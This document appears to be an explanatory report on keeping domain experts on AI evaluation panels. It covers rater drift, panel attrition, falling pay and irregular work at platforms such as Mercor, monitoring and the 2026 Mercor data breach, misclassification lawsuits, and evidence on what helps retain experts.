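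Experts can also improve with practice if someone tells them what to change. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) followed two groups of professional annotators for about a year. The annotators, who were not domain experts, held long conversations with a chatbot that answered from a set of documents and corrected its replies. Seven worked at IBM and could message the researchers directly. The other 40 worked for an outside company and exchanged all questions and feedback with the researchers through a company representative.

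In a pilot, both groups wrote short, easy conversations of about four questions. After feedback, the IBM annotators averaged 7.6 questions per conversation, while the outside group stayed at about four. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the IBM group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's, although the reviewers were the IBM annotators themselves. The groups also differed in experience and pay, as well as in direct contact. The IBM annotators were mostly more experienced and earned an hourly wage, while the outside group received a fee per accepted conversation, which gave them a reason to keep each one short.

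Practice without good feedback may not be enough. In a follow-up survey, three of the ten outside annotators who had each created more than 100 conversations still described the steps of the task in the wrong order. All seven IBM annotators got the order right.

### Standards that shift

People who do the same work for months may also get tired of it. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) predicts that new annotators' productivity will drop very quickly on demanding images, and that platform workers will tend to move to easier or better-paid projects. It recommends trials with a few candidates to find out how fast people really work.

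Experts' standards can change too. The clearest evidence comes from Congdon and McQueen's *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2000), in which 16 trained raters marked the writing of 8,285 pupils over seven days, then marked the first day's work again. Ten of the 16 were significantly stricter or more lenient at the end than at the start. No one seems to have published a similar test of experts who judge AI, but their work often lasts much longer than a week.

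Evaluators may also get used to one model. A lawyer who has read one model's memos for six months may stop noticing that they never give a firm conclusion. She may even start marking down other models for writing differently.

A developer can look for such changes by mixing the same old outputs, unlabeled, into the evaluators' work every few months. It should also give those outputs to new evaluators, who haven't had time to drift. The table shows an invented example with 100 old memos.

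| Who judged the old memos | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Current panel in January, when its members were new | 60% |
| The same people in July | 72% |
| New recruits in July | 63% |

The long-serving lawyers now approve 12 percentage points more of the same memos than they did in January. The July recruits are also three points more lenient than the January panel, perhaps because the developer changed the guidelines or recruited from a slightly different pool. The other nine points are probably drift. Suppose the panel approved 70% of the old model's memos in January and approves 78% of the new model's in July. That eight-point rise is smaller than the 12-point rise for memos that hadn't changed, so it isn't evidence that the model improved.

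The first two rows must cover the same people, because if the strictest lawyers left in between, the approval rate would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. The developer should also keep some old memos in reserve, because experts may remember the ones they have seen, and include memos by other models and by human lawyers. If approval rises only for the developer's own model, the panel has probably got used to its style.

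### How quickly a panel shrinks

If a panel starts with $N_0$ members and keeps a share $r$ of them each month, then after $t$ months

$$N_t = N_0\,r^t$$

of them are left. As an illustration, a panel of 50 that keeps 85% of its members each month has 50 × 0.85⁶, or about 19, of them left after six months. To stay at 50, it needs seven or eight recruits a month, or 90 a year. The recruits replace the people but not their experience. If the panel goes on like this, only about 19 of its 50 members at any time will have been there for six months or more.

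A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide how much to spend on keeping people. Suppose it costs $1,500 to find, screen and train one expert. If the panel kept 92% of its members each month instead of 85%, it would need four recruits a month instead of 7.5 and save $5,250 a month, or $105 per member. The developer could spend that much on retention and break even, before counting the value of the members' experience.

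People who drop out of long projects tend to do so early. In *Crowd Science User Contribution Patterns and Their Implications* (2015), Sauermann and Franzoni studied seven projects on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify galaxies and other scientific images. About 73% of the volunteers contributed on only one day, and the most active tenth did almost four-fifths of the work. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed US families since 1968, lost about 12% of its sample after the first interview but only 2.5% to 3% a year afterwards. Neither group judged AI or earned professional fees, but if experts behave similarly, money spent on their first few weeks will do more to keep them than the same money spent a year later.

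Expert platforms don't appear to publish attrition rates. A developer that measures its own should separate experts who quit from those whose project ended, because many departures are the client's or the platform's decision. Business Insider reported, for example, that xAI dropped more than 500 data labellers in September 2025 as it shifted towards specialists.

### Why experts stay

For people with another job, money and curiosity seem to matter most. *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*, a Spanish-language feature in El Cronista, describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. She joined Mercor when she had free time in the summer of 2025, and now earns as much from 20 hours of AI work a week as from 40 hours with families. The San Francisco pediatrician works 10 hours a week for Mercor on her days off from a full-time night-shift job.

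Some experts also enjoy the work. The car journalist in Mint's report says it has improved his own writing. *What domain experts really want from contributing to AI systems* (Zauhy, 2025) reports a Prolific survey of more than 100 experts, most of whom cited professional interest and a wish to influence AI in their field. However, Prolific sells access to these experts. The article also claims that thorough vetting helps to keep them, but it gives no retention figures, and a survey of current contributors can't show why others left.

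Others stay because they need the income. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a New York Magazine feature (2026; Chinese version by 科技迷M, reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*). One, a television producer who lost work to ChatGPT, has no other income. *Short Changed*, by Wilkins, quotes a worker who accepted a pay cut at Mercor because "we needed to have the guaranteed income." Low attrition may therefore reflect the job market more than the programme, and such experts may leave as soon as they find a proper job.

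### Irregular work and falling rates

Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that as projects went on, they had to do more in less time for lower pay. The writer whose first project vanished after a few days moved to another where tasks arrived in bursts. A manager would announce new work half an hour ahead, and everyone would rush to claim it before it ran out. A screenwriter with a child waited five weeks for a project that was always about to start, then worked in the evenings whenever tasks appeared. Irregular hours probably drive out the busiest experts first, since a doctor with fixed shifts, for example, can't claim tasks at such short notice.

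In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people tagged videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. Mercor said the new project offered steadier work and let people work more hours a week, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. Two months earlier, Mercor's chief executive had said on a podcast that the most important thing was having "phenomenal people that you treat incredibly well". Tagging videos was not expert work, but pay also fell on better-paid projects. The writer's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first, for harder work.

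Some people give up before they start. Dagens PS mentions repeated complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that don't lead to work. Others lose access involuntarily, like the worker who says a platform closed their account with $3,000 unpaid. These stories can't show how common the problems are, because they come from people with complaints, and reporters look for such people. The stories are consistent across several reports, though some of those reports draw on the same interviews.

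Many of the experts in these interviews were also uncomfortable about training a possible replacement. One documentary maker compared it to being handed a shovel to dig his own grave. But almost everyone quoted was still doing the work, so it is unclear how often this discomfort makes experts quit.

### Monitoring, secrecy and the Mercor breach

Mercor tracks contractors' computer activity with software called Insightful, and can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Data companies say they need such tracking to record hours accurately and prevent cheating, but it can also produce misleading records. The television producer feared losing the project, so he switched the software off while he read instructions and worked unpaid whenever he ran over the target time. His logged hours would then make the target look realistic when it wasn't.

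Confidentiality terms isolate experts from one another. Workers who learn the client's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues, and some worry so much about breaking the rules that they invent code names for projects that already have them. So an expert with a problem has few people to ask besides a manager.

Experts also have to trust a platform with a lot of personal information. On 27 March 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor and thousands of other companies used to connect software to AI models. The criminal group Lapsus$ later claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Mercor confirmed on 31 March that the attack had affected it. This timeline comes from Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a press release by a law firm looking for clients.

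Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The suits allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. One alleges that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that another relies on an Illinois law on AI-analysed video interviews. Mercor said that it "strongly" disputes the suits' "speculative claims", complies with the law, acted quickly and hired forensic experts to investigate.

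Meta paused its work with Mercor after a breach, so experts can lose projects as well as privacy when a platform is breached. There are no public figures on how many experts left because of it. A doctor whose interview video is stolen can't change her face the way she could change a password, and screenshots of her computer could include a patient's record. A platform that deletes interview videos after admitting experts and takes no screenshots would expose less data in a breach, and may find it easier to keep cautious professionals.

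### Disputes over employment status

Platforms usually treat experts as independent contractors, who get no minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks under US employment law. In December 2024, a former worker sued Scale AI in San Francisco, alleging that the company cut pay for tasks that ran over its time estimates, moved people to lower-paying projects without notice, and used software that took screenshots. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, reports that Scale disputed the claims but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement, which has preliminary court approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

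California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A company whose main product is expert feedback will find it hard to argue that giving such feedback is outside its usual business. But the settlement didn't decide the question, and other states use different tests.

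By April 2026, Mercor had faced three class actions over its use of contractors (Futurism, *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*). In another suit, filed in a Texas federal court on 8 May, the plaintiff alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). By June, Mercor had asked the judge to let a private arbitrator decide the case instead of the court (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). A July suit in California makes similar claims against a platform that recruits college students (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether experts who train AI are employees.

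The outcome could affect how developers keep experts. Fixed hours, compulsory training and close supervision may help keep a panel together, but they also give the company more control, which makes contractor status harder to defend. A developer that wants all three may do better to employ some experts part-time.

### Harder problems for the same fee

Many projects pay experts to write problems that a model can't solve, which gets harder as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he believes no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that he then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and gets an answer in half an hour.

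If a problem takes $h$ hours to write, the model fails a share $f$ of such problems, and another expert needs $v$ hours to check each one the model fails, then a useful problem takes

$$\frac{h}{f} + v$$

hours of expert time on average. Suppose writing takes two hours and checking takes one. If the model fails half the problems, each useful one takes five hours, or $500 at $100 an hour. If a better model fails only a tenth, it takes 21 hours and costs $2,100. Under a fixed fee of $500 for each problem that beats the model, the writer's own earnings would drop from $125 an hour to $25.

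Platforms don't always give experts enough time to write tasks that the model will fail. A retail expert told Dzieza that her target time for writing such a task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software and asked several chatbots for help, so the client didn't get the human expertise it had paid for. A developer can avoid this by paying for experts' time, including time spent on problems that the model solves, and by recalculating the target whenever it releases a better model.

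As dangerous answers become rarer, a physician has to read more good ones to find each bad one, and she may stop looking closely. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a tool among other objects. The volunteers missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained a tool, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. Reading medical advice differs from scanning pictures, but planting more bad answers in the sample might keep physicians alert as well as test them.

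### What might keep experts

No published experiment seems to have tested how to keep domain experts on an AI evaluation panel, so most of the evidence comes from other work.

**Predictable hours.** In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Mas and Pallais offered call-centre applicants different combinations of pay and schedule. On average, applicants would give up about 20% of their pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at a week's notice. Mercor's video taggers often had far less notice. Some might have accepted less money for steadier work, but they couldn't choose to keep the old terms. A developer could let experts book sessions two weeks ahead and send work only to those who have booked.

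To keep experts involved, a developer could pay them a retainer that guarantees a minimum number of paid hours each month. For 50 experts guaranteed two hours a month at $120 an hour, this would cost at most $12,000 a month, and nothing extra in months when the developer has enough work for everyone. The journal *Biology Open* has tried retainers for reviewers, but on too few papers to show whether retainers keep reviewers for longer.

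Telling experts **what their feedback changed** has better support. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Chandler and Kapelner paid about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to mark cells in medical images. Workers who were told that they were helping researchers by marking tumour cells completed more images than those given no explanation. Those told that their results would be discarded did less careful work. In *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing* (2016), Segal and colleagues sent messages to volunteers on Galaxy Zoo, a Zooniverse project. Telling volunteers how helpful they were increased their contributions, but only when the message arrived shortly before the time a program predicted they would leave.

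A platform can keep the developer anonymous and still tell a physician that her comments led to a new warning about penicillin. But it should wait until she has finished judging the new version, because if she knows about the fix, she may expect better answers and score them more generously.

**Contact with the team and with other experts** may help people stay and do better work, though Rosenthal and colleagues measured only the work. Their IBM annotators had a shared chat and could get immediate answers, and the annotators' questions helped the researchers improve the instructions for everyone else. When Mercor moved its video taggers to the lower-paid project, they lost the help and social channels and could no longer message one another. Experts who talk can also coordinate their verdicts, so a developer should let them discuss only items that everyone has finished.

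An experienced expert may also want **a more senior role**. At IBM, the annotators with direct access to the researchers became the reviewers of everyone's work. Reviewing a conversation took 30 to 45 minutes, while creating one took 60 to 75, so the change also gave them some variety. The nearest evidence on retention comes from Wikipedia. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), Gallus gave a purely symbolic award to randomly selected new editors on the German-language site, which raised the share still active the following month by about 20%. The study tested an award rather than a promotion, and Wikipedia's editors are volunteers. A developer that promotes its longest-serving experts should keep testing them on the old outputs, because a reviewer whose standards have drifted can pass those standards on to the whole panel.

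**Protected time** means that an employer lets an expert do the work during paid hours. This would help people like the children's doctor, who now does it on her days off. Hospitals in the American College of Surgeons' quality registry similarly employ trained staff to record the results of operations. *Toward Robust Information* (Shiloach et al., 2010) found that auditors disagreed with about 3.2% of the registry's entries in 2005 but only 1.6% in 2008. A long-running programme can therefore become more accurate, though these staff mostly copy facts from medical records instead of making judgements.

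A developer could pay a hospital for half a day a week of a cardiologist's time, which would give her a predictable schedule and the hospital money to cover her absence. The developer should choose a hospital that hasn't bought the chatbot she is evaluating, because a hospital that had would have a stake in her findings. The agreement should also name a second cardiologist, so the work doesn't stop when the first one changes jobs.
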